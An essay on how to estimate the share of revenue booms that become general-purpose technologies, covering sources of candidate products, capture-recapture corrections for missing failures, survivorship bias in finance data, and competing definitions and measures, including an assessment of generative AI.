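Nobody seems to have followed every product in these records after its boom to see how important it became, so the success rate is not yet known. The advantage of the census is that a researcher could use it to calculate that rate without first choosing which products seem interesting.

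### What buyers could find in a directory

Old trade directories can help find products that the census groups into broad categories. For *Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations* (1982), the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper used the Thomas Register, a buyers' guide that listed American manufacturers by product. They counted how many companies made each of 46 products from year to year. Typically, a few companies made a new product at first, many more entered, and later a large number dropped out.

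The 46 products include computers and transistors, but also electric blankets, zips and artificial Christmas trees. Few histories of great inventions cover products like artificial Christmas trees, so a directory is a good place to look for them.

If computers and transistors were the only general-purpose technologies among the 46, the share would be about 4%. That is not a base rate for revenue booms, because Gort and Klepper did not select products by how fast their sales grew. They also chose their products around 1980, when the fate of most was already clear. A better method would be to go through the directory's old editions, note every new product heading, and follow each one whether or not anyone has heard of it.

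The directory's other weakness is that it lists manufacturers but not their sales. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe how Alexander Graham Bell's company kept competitors out of the telephone business using his broad patent claims, which the Supreme Court upheld. While those patents lasted, the number of manufacturers would have been a poor guide to how fast the business was growing. Conversely, dozens of small companies might make a cheap product whose sales never reached 0.01% of GDP. A sudden increase in manufacturers is therefore only a reason to look for sales figures.

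### What experts were excited about

For recent decades, there are also yearly lists of technologies that experts expected to matter. The best known is the research firm Gartner's hype cycle, which places technologies on a curve that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs towards wide use. In the 2024 edition, Gartner listed 25 technologies and put generative AI just past the peak.

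Each year's chart records what Gartner's analysts thought at the time, including their mistakes. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed what had become of the technologies, after a quick search turned up no earlier review. He thought an "alarming number" of the trends were "flashes in the pan". The first chart, from 1995, included emergent computing, which most people have forgotten, and object-oriented programming, a way of organising computer code that is now routine. Speech recognition seemed almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

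The Economist extended his work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Of those that reach the disappointment stage, about six in ten do not recover.

Some technologies reach wide use without falling into the trough. The Economist gives cloud computing and social media as examples. Neither figure is therefore the share that succeeded, but together they give a rough range for it. Suppose 20 of 100 technologies complete the cycle. If four in ten recover from the trough, those 20 came from a group of 50 that fell into it. The other 50 never entered the trough. Some of them may have gone straight into wide use, while others faded early or are still too young to judge. The share that reached wide use is 20% if none of those 50 did and 70% if all of them did.

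The Economist's two estimates are loose, and that range assumes they describe the same group of technologies. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the newspaper that hype cycles are hard to test because they use "vibe-based data". Gartner's analysts judge where each technology belongs on the curve, and they do not follow every technology to the end. The smartphone first appeared on the curve in 2006, on the upward slope, apparently without an earlier place at the peak. Even the bottom of the range, 20%, would be too high for general-purpose technologies, since many products reach wide use without making many further inventions possible.

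MIT Technology Review has published a similar list since 2001, usually of ten breakthrough technologies a year. The experts who pick them have some freedom in how they choose, but Duarte and Zhang (2025), in *techno-optimism and the flop*, found that the only question they consistently asked was whether a technology could "change our lives". They were judging future importance before anyone could know it, so the list should contain plenty of failures.

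In 2021 the magazine looked back at its first list. *AI Talk* (2021), a company blog from 3M Health Information Systems, discussed the results and called brain-machine interfaces and flexible transistors disappointments, and data mining and natural language processing successes. Natural language processing produced today's chatbots, but ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, more than twenty years after the list. These four examples from a list of ten do not give a success rate.

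Jeffrey Funk, a critic of technology forecasts, prefers to check predictions against later sales. His *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (2019) uses the example of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2001 America's National Science Foundation forecast that it would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. Funk put the market for the two most-hyped materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, at far less than $5 billion in 2019. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap, because the forecast covered all of nanotechnology, but Funk's figure still suggests that neither material came close to justifying the excitement.

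Market size is a useful check because it is measured in the same unit as the entry rule. It also shows that many technologies on lists of this kind never had a revenue boom. Carbon nanotubes probably never sold enough to qualify. Nuclear fusion certainly did not. Funk notes that it had received more than $30 billion in American research funding without generating any electricity. Counting these technologies as failed revenue booms would make the success rate too low.

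A sample chosen by hype can greatly understate how often revenue booms become general-purpose technologies, whereas a list of great inventions will overstate it. Suppose that 20 of 100 hyped technologies had revenue booms, and four of those 20 became general-purpose technologies. The success rate for revenue booms is 20%, but if no other technology on the list succeeded, dividing by all 100 would give only 4%.

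Funk also complains that Technology Review has forecast essentially the same technologies in different years under different names. A researcher would have to merge these entries before counting. The four main themes of Gartner's 2024 list all concern computing or the way people use it, so a new drug or a new way of extracting gas could have a revenue boom without appearing there.

### Which lists to combine

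No single list covers enough of the economy, so it makes sense to use the most complete sales records for each kind of product and search other lists for candidates that don't show up in those records.

| What customers bought | Main source of cases | Where to look for hidden candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufactured goods | Product tables in the original census volumes | New headings in the Thomas Register |
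| Transport, post, telephone calls and electricity | Yearly returns to governments and regulators | Trade yearbooks from the time |
| Software and online services | Surveys of service industries and company accounts, including those of companies that have closed | Gartner's and MIT Technology Review's yearly lists |

The researcher should apply the same sales test to every candidate, wherever it was found. This removes carbon nanotubes, nuclear fusion and most other technologies that attracted attention but few customers. If a candidate's sales figures have not survived, the researcher should record it as unknown and calculate the success rate with and without it. Dropping the unknowns altogether would inflate the success rate, because historians are more likely to have reconstructed the early sales of a technology that became important.

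Searching all these records would be slow, especially those from before 1958. A researcher without enough time could draw product headings at random and follow only those. This would make the estimated success rate less certain without biasing it. Choosing the most promising headings would bias the estimate, since a heading looks promising today mainly because we know what became of the product.

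The hindsight lists are still useful for checking the search. If radio or the telephone had a revenue boom but is missing from the sample, something went wrong in the search. But adding the missing technology to the sample brings survivorship bias back. Suppose a search finds 40 of the 80 booms in the invented example, including four of the eight successes. Its success rate is 10%, which is correct. If the researcher then adds the four missing successes because they are famous, but not the 36 missing failures, which nobody has heard of, the rate rises to eight out of 44, or 18%.

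If a famous technology is missing from the sample, it is better to find out why and extend the search to every product missed for the same reason. For example, if the telephone is missing because a manufacturing census excludes services, the researcher should search the records of all communication services from the period, including those that closed. This may add several failures along with the telephone, or only the telephone. Either result is acceptable because the researcher did not choose it.

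For each boom, the researcher should also record every list that includes it, even after finding its sales figures, because the overlap between lists can help estimate how many booms are missing from all of them.

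## Estimating how many booms are still missing

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, can also estimate how many booms are missing from every list. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make another catch. If they marked 100 fish and a quarter of the later catch has marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the total, so the lake holds about 400. *Capture-recapture methods in epidemiology* describes how epidemiologists use overlapping lists of patients in the same way to estimate how many cases nobody recorded.

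Suppose a researcher finds 40 revenue booms in census tables and 30 in a separate search that starts from a trade directory. Fifteen booms are on both lists, so the researcher has found 55 in total. The census list contains half of the booms on the directory list. If it also contains half of all booms, there were about 80.

In 1951 the statistician D. G. Chapman adjusted this calculation to make it more accurate for small samples:

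N = (A + 1)(B + 1)/(M + 1) − 1

N is the estimated total, A and B are the lengths of the lists, and M is the number of cases on both. Here the formula gives 41 × 31/16 − 1, or about 78, so roughly 23 booms are on neither list. Adding one to M also keeps the formula defined when the lists share no cases.

The gap between recorded and actual events can be much larger than this. *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* (Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to suicides in Cambodia, which has no adequate official figures. In 2012 one newspaper reported 106 deaths and another reported 64, but only 12 appeared in both. Together the newspapers reported 158 different deaths, and the formula gives an estimated total of 534.

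Tyers, in the notes to a piece of statistical software, lists the assumptions behind the formula. For booms, they amount to four conditions:

- Both lists cover the same countries and years and use the same entry rule.
- On at least one of the lists, every boom had the same chance of inclusion.
- Being on one list does not change a boom's chance of being on the other.
- The researcher recognises every boom that is on both.

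### Why successes and failures need separate estimates

Booms are unlikely to have equal chances of being listed, because successes are easier to remember and better documented. Suppose that ten booms on the census list and nine on the directory list became general-purpose technologies, and that all nine are on both lists. Applying the formula separately to successes and failures gives a different total.

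| Invented example | Census list | Directory list | On both | Named | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All booms together | 40 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 78 |
| Successes only | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures only | 30 | 21 | 6 | 45 | 96 |

The researcher has probably found every success but fewer than half of the failures. The census list contains all nine successes on the directory list but only six of its 21 failures. Pooling successes and failures suggests that the census search found half of all booms, which is far too high a share for failures. The pooled estimate therefore leaves out 28 failures.

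The success rate is 18% (10 of 55) using only the named booms, 13% (10 of 78) using the combined estimate, and 9% (10 of 106) using the separate estimates. Capture–recapture with a combined estimate therefore removes only about half of the error.

Some failures are also better recorded than others. A spectacular flop may be almost as well known as a success, while a product that quietly went out of fashion leaves few records. Suppose ten of the 45 named failures were spectacular, with eight on the census list, six on the directory list and four on both. The formula then gives about 12 spectacular failures in all. The other 35 were quiet, with 22 on the census list, 15 on the directory list and two on both, which gives about 122. The unrounded estimates add up to about 133 failures rather than 96, which would make the success rate 7%.

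Each split leaves fewer matches in each group. The estimate of 122 quiet failures depends on only two matches, and a third match would cut it to 91. Splitting by outcome is still worth doing because the difference between successes and failures is large and directly affects the rate. Further splits make sense only where each group still has a reasonable number of matches.

### When the overlap misleads

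When compilers copy from each other's lists, the search looks more complete than it was. Suppose the directory list's compiler had added ten failures from the census list. The directory list would then have 31 failures, 16 of them on both lists. The estimated number of failures would fall from 96 to 57, and the success rate would rise from 9% to 15%, without any new information about the booms.

Lists can be related even if nobody copied. Gartner's analysts and the editors of MIT Technology Review follow much of the same news, so a technology that excites one group will often excite the other. Statisticians measure this with an odds ratio, which is the odds of being on one list for cases on the other list, divided by the odds for cases not on it. The ratio is 1 if the lists are independent. In simulations by Sangnawakij and colleagues with a true population of 250, the average estimate was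 202 when the odds ratio was about 2.2 and 177 when it was about 6. They consider a positive relationship the most likely kind in practice. Such a relationship makes the estimated number of failures too low, so the 9% in the example is more likely to be too high than too low.

A researcher cannot calculate the odds ratio from two lists alone, because that requires the number of cases on neither list, which is what the researcher is trying to find. But the researcher can try several values. In the example, an odds ratio of 2 would double the estimate of unrecorded failures from 51 to about 103 and lower the success rate to 6%. An odds ratio of 3 would lower it to 5%.

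A third list can help narrow down the odds ratio between the first two. Suppose a search of old trade-fair catalogues finds 20 failures, of which four are on both the census and directory lists, four are only on the census list, four are only on the directory list, and eight are on neither. The odds of being on the directory list are 4 to 4 for the failures on the census list and 4 to 8 for the others, so the odds ratio is 2 for products in the catalogues. The researcher still has to assume that the same ratio holds for failures that none of the three searches found.

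Lists can also overlap too little if they cover different parts of the economy. A list of 40 booms in manufactured goods and a list of 30 in software might share only one product. The formula would then give a total of more than 600, even if both lists were nearly complete. Researchers should therefore compare lists within one kind of product, such as manufactured goods, and then add up the results.

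Fuzzy boundaries between technologies also make it harder to match the lists. A census might list "talking machines" and a directory "phonographs", and a researcher who didn't know they were the same thing would miss a match. Medical researchers have this problem with misspelt names. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, treat a missed match between two lists of diabetics like a tag that has fallen off an animal, and estimate how often it happens. If our researcher missed two of the six shared failures, the estimate would rise from 96 failures to 135. Wrongly matching two pairs of different products would lower it to 75. The success rate would be 7% in the first case and 12% in the second, so researchers need to decide what counts as one technology before they compare the lists.

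Small overlaps make estimates unreliable even when the lists are independent and every match is correct. One more match among the failures would lower their estimated number from 96 to 84, and one fewer would raise it to 113. With very few matches, the formula also tends to give too low a total. Sangnawakij and colleagues simulated a population of 50 in which one list caught a tenth of the cases and the other a fifth, so an average of one case was on both. The estimates were 26% too low on average. With a population of 250 and the same chances, this error almost disappeared. Six matches are enough to keep the average error small, but any single estimate is still imprecise.

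### Giving rare finds more weight

A researcher who knows how likely each boom was to leave a record can correct the count more directly with inverse-probability weighting. Each recorded boom counts as one divided by its chance of being recorded, so a failure with a one-in-five chance counts as five. Wald allowed for the missing bombers in the same way.

Weighting allows the chance of leaving a record to vary from case to case, unlike a single correction for all failures. Suppose a researcher finds ten successes, 20 failures at large companies and ten failures at small ones. The success rate among these 40 booms is 25%. If every success was certain to leave a record, the ten successes still count as ten. If half of the failures at large companies left a record, the 20 count as 40. If only a fifth of those at small companies did, the ten count as 50. There were then about 100 booms, and the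 success rate was 10%.

If researchers set the chance of finding a boom themselves, for example by drawing one in ten census headings at random, they know it exactly. Each boom found that way counts as ten, whether it succeeded or failed. Otherwise they have to estimate the chance, and one way is to use the overlap between lists. Six of the 21 failures on the directory list are also on the census list, so the chance that the census search found a failure was about 29%. The 30 failures on the census list then represent 105 failures in total, close to the 96 from Chapman's formula. The two methods use the same information, so their agreement does not confirm the result.

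The estimate is unstable when some failures had a very small chance of being recorded. A failure with a one-in-50 chance counts as 50, so whether the researcher finds it can decide the result.

Weighting cannot correct for failures that had no chance of being recorded, because it works by counting recorded cases of the same kind more than once. Suppose that, besides the 100 booms above, another 50 products boomed and collapsed between two censuses and appear in no other source. The true success rate is then 6.7% rather than 10%. Capture–recapture has the same limitation, since a product that could not have appeared on either list has no effect on the overlap between them.

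The researcher can limit the claim to booms that could have left a record, but this is safe only if the limit depends on something known when a boom begins. For example, a success rate for manufactured goods is still useful to someone looking at a new manufactured good. Limiting the claim to booms that lasted at least ten years makes the rate much less useful, because nobody knows at the start of a boom whether it will last that long.

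### How large the bias has been in finance

Finance researchers can measure survivorship bias because they can often recover a nearly complete list of the funds or shares that once existed. Their results suggest that the size and even the direction of the bias depend on how the failures disappear.

*Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) shows that investment funds with good past returns can seem to keep doing well even if past returns predict nothing. Suppose there are 200 funds with unskilled managers. A hundred are cautious and return 5% every year. The other hundred take large risks, with an even chance each year of gaining 25% or losing 15%, which also averages 5%. Any fund that loses money closes. After two years, all the cautious funds are left, along with about 25 risky ones that gained 25% twice. The survivors' average return is 9% a year instead of 5%, and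 every survivor that did very well in the first year did very well again in the second. An investor who saw only these funds would want to buy last year's winners, although each still has an even chance of losing 15% next year.

Brown and colleagues used numerical examples to show that the effect could be strong enough to explain the evidence, but they did not measure its actual size. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) measured it using records of American funds, including those that had closed. Leaving out the closed funds raised average returns by 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples, but by one point a year in samples longer than 15 years. Over 15 years, an extra point a year overstates an investment's final value by roughly 15%. The bias grew with time because funds tended to close after several bad years rather than one. A history of technology covers far longer periods,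 which gives failures more time to drop out of the record.

The same research found that leaving out closed funds made good performance look less persistent, the opposite of the effect in the example of the 200 funds. Funds that kept doing badly had closed, so many of the poor performers that remained had recovered. Applying a correction from finance to technologies would therefore be a mistake, because their records disappear for different reasons.

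Share prices provide a second measurement. CRSP, the database Greenwood and colleagues used to study industry booms, keeps companies that later went bankrupt, but it has often lacked the final loss to their shareholders. Shumway (1997) found in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data* that CRSP lacked correct figures for most shares that stock exchanges had removed since 1962 for bankruptcy or other negative reasons. Removal usually surprised investors, so the last recorded price did not already reflect the loss. Shumway used prices from trading outside the exchanges to show that the missing losses were large.

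Researchers still correct for this. *Information on the preprocessed CRSP data set* (Hillert, 2025) describes a version of the database that runs to the end of 2024. That version fills in a loss when the final return is missing after a removal of this kind, using 30% for shares on the New York and American exchanges and 55% for those on Nasdaq. If 95 of 100 Nasdaq shares gain 10% in a year and the exchange removes the other five, ignoring those five gives an average return of 10%, but counting each as a 55% loss gives 6.75%.

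This correction can overturn a finding as well as change an average. Earlier studies had found that shares in small Nasdaq companies earned more than shares in large ones. Shumway and Warther (1999) estimated the 55% loss in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data and Its Implications* and found no evidence of that advantage after including the loss.

Shumway's approach would also suit booms whose records stop before their outcome is clear. A researcher could draw a few of these booms at random, search for their outcomes much more thoroughly, and apply their success rate to the rest. Technologies whose records stop early, like shares whose records stop early, are unlikely to have done as well as the others.

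### What corrected numbers cannot fix

Missing failures also distort the lessons that people draw from successes. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) argues that companies learn by watching other companies, mostly survivors, so practices that do not improve performance can look as if they do. Its main example is risk-taking. Among the 200 funds, the risky ones did no better on average than the cautious ones, but every fund with a return of 25% was risky. Someone who studied only those top performers would conclude that taking risks improves returns.

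In an article on this research for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) describes a seminar where Denrell heard that people who had founded several companies were unusually persistent and good at winning support for ideas that others doubted. He thought failing spectacularly would require the same qualities, since a bad idea loses far more money if its founder persists and persuades others to invest. Revenue booms may be similar, because heavy advertising and low introductory prices can help a useful technology spread but can also produce several years of soaring sales for a product that people later abandon.

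Denrell thought that missing data was at least half of the problem, and that statistical methods could correct for it if it were the only problem. The other part is that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know the result, calling a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Estimating the number of missing booms doesn't correct for this. A researcher who wants to compare successes with failures should use documents written at the time to record what each boom looked like, ideally without knowing which technologies became important.

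## Deciding which booms became general-purpose technologies

After listing the booms and estimating how many are missing from the list, the researcher has to judge which ones became general-purpose technologies. Economists disagree about which technologies qualify. Some accept only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while others see several at work in every period. The choice between these views can change the success rate several-fold.

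### From three criteria to six

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper. Their definition, as Nuvolari summarises it in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, has the same three parts as the one used so far: wide use, continuing improvement and further invention. The further inventions have to come in the industries that adopt the technology, which separates a general-purpose technology from a merely popular product.

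A later definition is more demanding. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give six characteristics and require a technology to have all of them:

1. It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies. Engineers use computers to design chips, for example, and the new chips make computers better.
2. It makes possible many inventions that are not part of it. Electricity helped to make the electronic computer possible, which in turn made the internet possible.
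3. Some of those inventions change the economy, and often politics and society too, as social media have done.
4. It has no close substitute. Most devices that run on electricity could not run on anything else.
5. It has a wide array of applications, either because it has many uses, like electricity, or because much of the economy needs its one use, like railways.
6. It starts out crude, often with few uses, and grows more complex.

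A technology with the potential to meet these conditions may still fall short. Bekar and colleagues give the example of hydrogen fuel cells, which have many of the right characteristics but have never been efficient enough to spread through the economy. The sixth characteristic also makes success hard to date. The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can name the year.

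The six characteristics do not include an effect on economic growth, but Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, writing in 2005, required a technology to be "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". Shops, hospitals and astronomers all use lasers, which caused no great disruption because they fitted easily into the existing economy. Bekar and colleagues count lasers as general-purpose, but lasers would probably fail Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition.

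Bekar and colleagues object that if the definition includes an effect on growth, nobody can use it to ask whether general-purpose technologies raise growth. Such a definition would also be hard to apply, because several of these technologies are usually spreading at once. In simulations of a model by Carlaw and Lipsey, their effects mostly cancelled out in the figures for the whole economy, so someone judging a single boom could learn little from national productivity statistics.

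### A long list and a short one

*Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005) lists 24 general-purpose technologies in human history, starting with the domestication of plants. The list includes bronze, printing, the three-masted sailing ship, railways, motor vehicles and the computer, as well as ways of organising work, such as the factory system.

The successes and the booms have to come from the same countries and years. Many of these 24 technologies are far older than any sales records and could never enter the sample of revenue booms, so dividing 24 by the number of booms would be a mistake.

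In his review, the historian Joel Mokyr (2006) admired the book but doubted that its list was consistent. He pointed out that ships and printing presses each produce one kind of output, whereas electricity goes into making many other goods. He also asked why the list left out the screw, which almost every machine needs. Bekar and colleagues later answered that screws have close substitutes in each of their uses. This is reasonable, since nails, rivets and glue can often do the same job, but it makes the classification depend heavily on what a coder accepts as a close substitute.

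Bekar and colleagues offer two definitions to deal with ships and railways. One requires a technology to have many uses across most of the economy. The other, which they prefer, requires only that most of the economy uses it, so the printing press, railways, motor vehicles and aeroplanes also qualify.

The narrowest list of general-purpose technologies contains only steam, electricity and perhaps information technology. Nuvolari reports that the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright worried about the growing lists as early as 1999. They thought history might be too short for so many separate revolutions, and that some entries could be parts of a deeper breakthrough.

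Even on the short list, it is unclear where one technology ends and another begins. Nuvolari argues that low-pressure and high-pressure steam engines looked much alike but depended on different bodies of knowledge, and that mines, factories and ships each developed high-pressure steam in their own way. Nathan Rosenberg and Trajtenberg seem to accept only one design, the Corliss engine, as general-purpose for American manufacturing. A researcher could therefore count steam as one technology or several, and would still face that choice after defining success.

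To see how the choice affects the rate, suppose the eight successes among the 80 invented booms were railways, motor vehicles, aeroplanes, lasers, electricity, personal computers, the internet and smartphones.

| Definition | Successes | Booms | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the economy uses it | 8 | 80 | 10% |
| It has many uses across most of the economy | 5 | 80 | 6% |
| Only steam, electricity and information technology | 2 | 78 | 3% |

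The second definition removes the three forms of transport. The third also removes lasers and treats personal computers, the internet and smartphones as a single boom, which reduces the total to 78. These changes in definition alone cut the rate by three-quarters.

### Is the category arbitrary?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the concept of a general-purpose technology is very useful. Bekar and colleagues treat his criticism as representative of historians' views and quote two of his examples. The cotton gin had a single purpose but arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly any effect. Field also questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a class. If they don't, a base rate for general-purpose technologies would partly reflect how economists tend to classify technologies.

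Bekar and colleagues reply that the felt-tipped pen fails their fourth test because it has many close substitutes, and that their theory allows other inventions to matter as much as general-purpose ones. They accept that the boundary is a matter of degree, but point out that economists also distinguish capital-intensive from labour-intensive industries, even though industries vary continuously between the two.

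This is a good defence of the concept for theorists, who can work with clear cases like electricity and ignore the doubtful ones. A base rate needs a firmer boundary because the researcher has to classify every doubtful case, and with eight successes among 80 booms, each one moves the rate by more than a percentage point. Field's example of the cotton gin also shows that a boom can fail this test and still have done a great deal for the economy.

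Jeffrey Funk, the critic who checked forecasts of nanotechnology against later sales, argues in Mind Matters' *The Allure of General Purpose Technologies* that the label "general-purpose technology" feeds hype. He says it encourages investors to back technologies meant for everyone before anyone has found a use in which they are much better than what they replace. Steam engines and early computers started with specific uses, pumping water out of coal mines and accounting. Venture capitalists also take a fee of about 2% of the money they raise, so they can profit from hype even if the technology fails.

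Funk was responding to a newspaper article that explained the disappointments of the metaverse, blockchain and self-driving vehicles by calling them general-purpose technologies, which need time because so much else has to change around them. That explanation could excuse almost any failure. Coders can avoid this problem by judging a technology only on what it has already done. Funk's own test, whether a technology has found a profitable niche, would not help them much, because most booms that pass the entry rule already have many paying customers.

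### Tests that use patents

Some researchers have tried to replace judgement with measurement, usually of patents. Patents cite earlier patents, so the citations a patent receives can show how widely the invention influenced others. To calculate one common measure of generality, researchers square each industry's share of those citations and subtract the sum of the squares from one. The score is 0 if all the citations come from one industry, and 1 − 5 × 0.2², or 0.8, if they come equally from five.

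In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used a measure of this type to test electricity, which is on almost every list of general-purpose technologies. They examined how patents granted between 1976 and 2002 cited patents from the 1920s. Electricity patents were less general than those in some other fields, including chemicals, and received fewer citations each. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

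Bekar and colleagues think this result reflects the limits of patent data more than the nature of electricity. Someone who patents a washing machine has no reason to cite the invention of electric power, and people mention a technology less often as it becomes more common. Replacing a central drive shaft with a motor on each machine let factory owners arrange their machines in the order of production. This changed manufacturing, but much of that redesign never appeared in a patent. Moser and Nicholas also lacked data on computers and communications, two of the largest users of electricity, and they classed an improved electrical contact as chemistry because its silver-copper alloy was the new part.

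These objections are convincing, but Bekar and colleagues go further, arguing that patent data can support but never refute the claim that a technology is general-purpose. They borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which finding an angel would prove that angels exist but failing to find one would not disprove it. A claim becomes refutable only when it has limits, as in "there is a visible angel in this room."

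A coder therefore needs a claim with a set period and scope that evidence could show to be false, such as "within 40 years, businesses in most American industries were using it." If the claim is only "this technology is general-purpose," a coder who finds no evidence of wide use can always assume that the evidence has yet to be found, and a forgotten product would never count as a failure.

Patent citations also take about a decade to become informative, according to *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022). Four of the five earlier patent studies it discusses relied on citations from later patents. In the fifth, Sergio Petralia (2020) instead measures how many classes of patents mention the technology, how fast its own patents are growing in number, and how many other classes appear on those patents. These measures correspond roughly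 to wide use, continuing improvement and further invention.

His method suits recent technologies better, but it still measures invention more than use. Some technologies also do not match any set of patent classes. The US patent office, for example, spreads artificial intelligence across many classes.

### What 202 million job advertisements show

Goldfarb and colleagues used job advertisements instead, because companies often have to hire people before they can use or improve a new technology. Their data cover 202,049,236 American job postings from January 2010 to October 2019, which Burning Glass Technologies collected from more than 40,000 online job boards. They found 21 technologies on Gartner's yearly lists that also appeared as skills in the postings.

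Six of these often appeared in the same advertisements: machine learning, data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence and natural language processing. Goldfarb and colleagues used machine learning to represent the group in their main comparison, which therefore covered 16 technologies.

They compared the 16 technologies on four measures. The first is how evenly job postings that mention the technology are spread across industries. They calculated this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every industry has the same share and close to 1 when one industry has nearly all the postings. The second and third are the number of research jobs that mention the technology and their share of all its postings, which are both signs that people are still improving it. The fourth is how evenly those research jobs are spread across industries, which indicates whether the technology's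 users are also inventing things with it.

An earlier draft by Goldfarb and colleagues ranks the technologies on each measure for 2019, with 1 the most favourable. The last column, which the draft does not include, averages the four ranks and counts them equally:

| Technology | Spread across industries | Number of research jobs | Research share | Spread of research jobs | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
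| Machine learning | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Robotics | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Cloud computing | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 5.00 |
| Telecommunications | 1 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 6.00 |
| 3D printing | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6.50 |
| Geographic information systems | 6 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 7.25 |
| Internet of things | 8 | 7 | 12 | 4 | 7.75 |
| CRISPR gene editing | 15 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 8.00 |
| Polymer science | 13 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 8.50 |
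| Virtual reality | 12 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 9.25 |
| Blockchain | 9 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 10.00 |
| Nanotechnology | 14 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 10.25 |
| Service-oriented software | 4 | 14 | 15 | 12 | 11.25 |
| Quantum computing | 16 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 13.00 |
| Web 2.0 | 11 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 13.00 |
| Radio-frequency tags | 10 | 15 | 16 | 14 | 13.75 |

Machine learning is the only technology in the top five on every measure. Research jobs made up 71% of postings for CRISPR, a method of editing genes, the highest share of any technology, but few industries were hiring for it, so one measure is not enough. Goldfarb and colleagues have no formula for combining the four measures and rely on judgement, so the average is only a rough guide.

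As a check, they applied a version of Petralia's method to the same technologies. Most of their measures agreed with the patent measures and helped predict them five years ahead, even after allowing for earlier patents. The exception was the research share, which tended to be lower for technologies with more patents. The agreement is encouraging, but there is no independent list of correct answers to test either method against.

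The study changed only modestly before publication. The draft began with 22 technologies, and the 2022 version dropped one of them, virtual machines. That version also includes a caution against drawing a bold conclusion from machine learning beating telecommunications, because telecommunications was already more mature. The journal *Research Policy* published the study in 2023 under the same title.

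The main weakness of these measures for counting revenue booms is that they only rank technologies against each other, so one would come first even if none of the 16 were general-purpose. The ranks also depend on the year. Job postings for machine learning rose from 7,255 in 2010 to 152,002 in 2019, and it would not have stood out on the 2010 figures. A technology can also be too familiar to measure this way. Employers no longer ask for people who can use email, for example. Electricity would do badly in this test for a similar reason, as it did in the patent test.

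### Applying the criteria to generative AI

The postings end three years before ChatGPT. More recent studies have applied the three original criteria to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code. Calvino, Haerle and Liu concluded in a 2025 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that generative AI appears to meet all three and has "considerable potential" to qualify. Their evidence includes patents in more than 21 fields between 2000 and 2023. According to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, software accounted for 32,780 of these patents, more than five times as many as the next field, life and medical sciences. Despite this range, most of the activity could still be close to where the technology began.

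*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) examines each criterion in more detail. The evidence for improvement is strongest. The amount of computation needed to train a model of a given size halved about every eight months until 2024, and the price of a unit of computing power on ordinary graphics chips fell by about 98% between 2007 and 2024. The evidence of further inventions is newer and includes software agents that handle medical paperwork or fix computer code, and systems that help robots map their surroundings.

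Wide use is harder to establish, because the result depends on who is surveyed and what counts as use. In a representative survey by the US Census Bureau, about 17% of firms were using some kind of AI in March 2026, whereas McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025 from a sample with many large corporations. In a Gallup poll, half of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily. A coder would call AI widespread if any use at a large company were enough, but not if the standard were regular use by a majority of workers.

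In their introduction, Baily and colleagues call the evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology "suggestive". In their conclusion, they write that there is strong evidence that it has the potential to be one. Only the first claim is about what has already happened. They also warn that companies may be slow to reorganise around AI, and note that the rise in productivity from computing came about fifty years after the transistor. On this evidence, a careful coder would have to code generative AI as undecided for now.

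They add a second category, the "invention in the method of invention", which makes research more efficient, as the microscope did. Such a technology could be very important without being used outside laboratories, so a rule based only on wide use would underrate it. Coders should record these cases separately and count them as general-purpose only if they also meet the main definition.

### A rule with four outcomes

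Two outcomes, success and failure, would hide too much. A product that vanished tells us something different from one that still sells well in a single industry, and neither resembles a boom that is only six years old. Coders can instead choose among four:

| Outcome | What the coder has to find |
| --- | --- |
| General-purpose | Within the outcome window, the technology met every part of the definition |
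| Settled into one industry | People still use it, but mainly in one industry or for one limited purpose |
| Collapsed | Most of its users gave it up before it had met the definition |
| Undecided | The window is still open, or too few records survive to judge |

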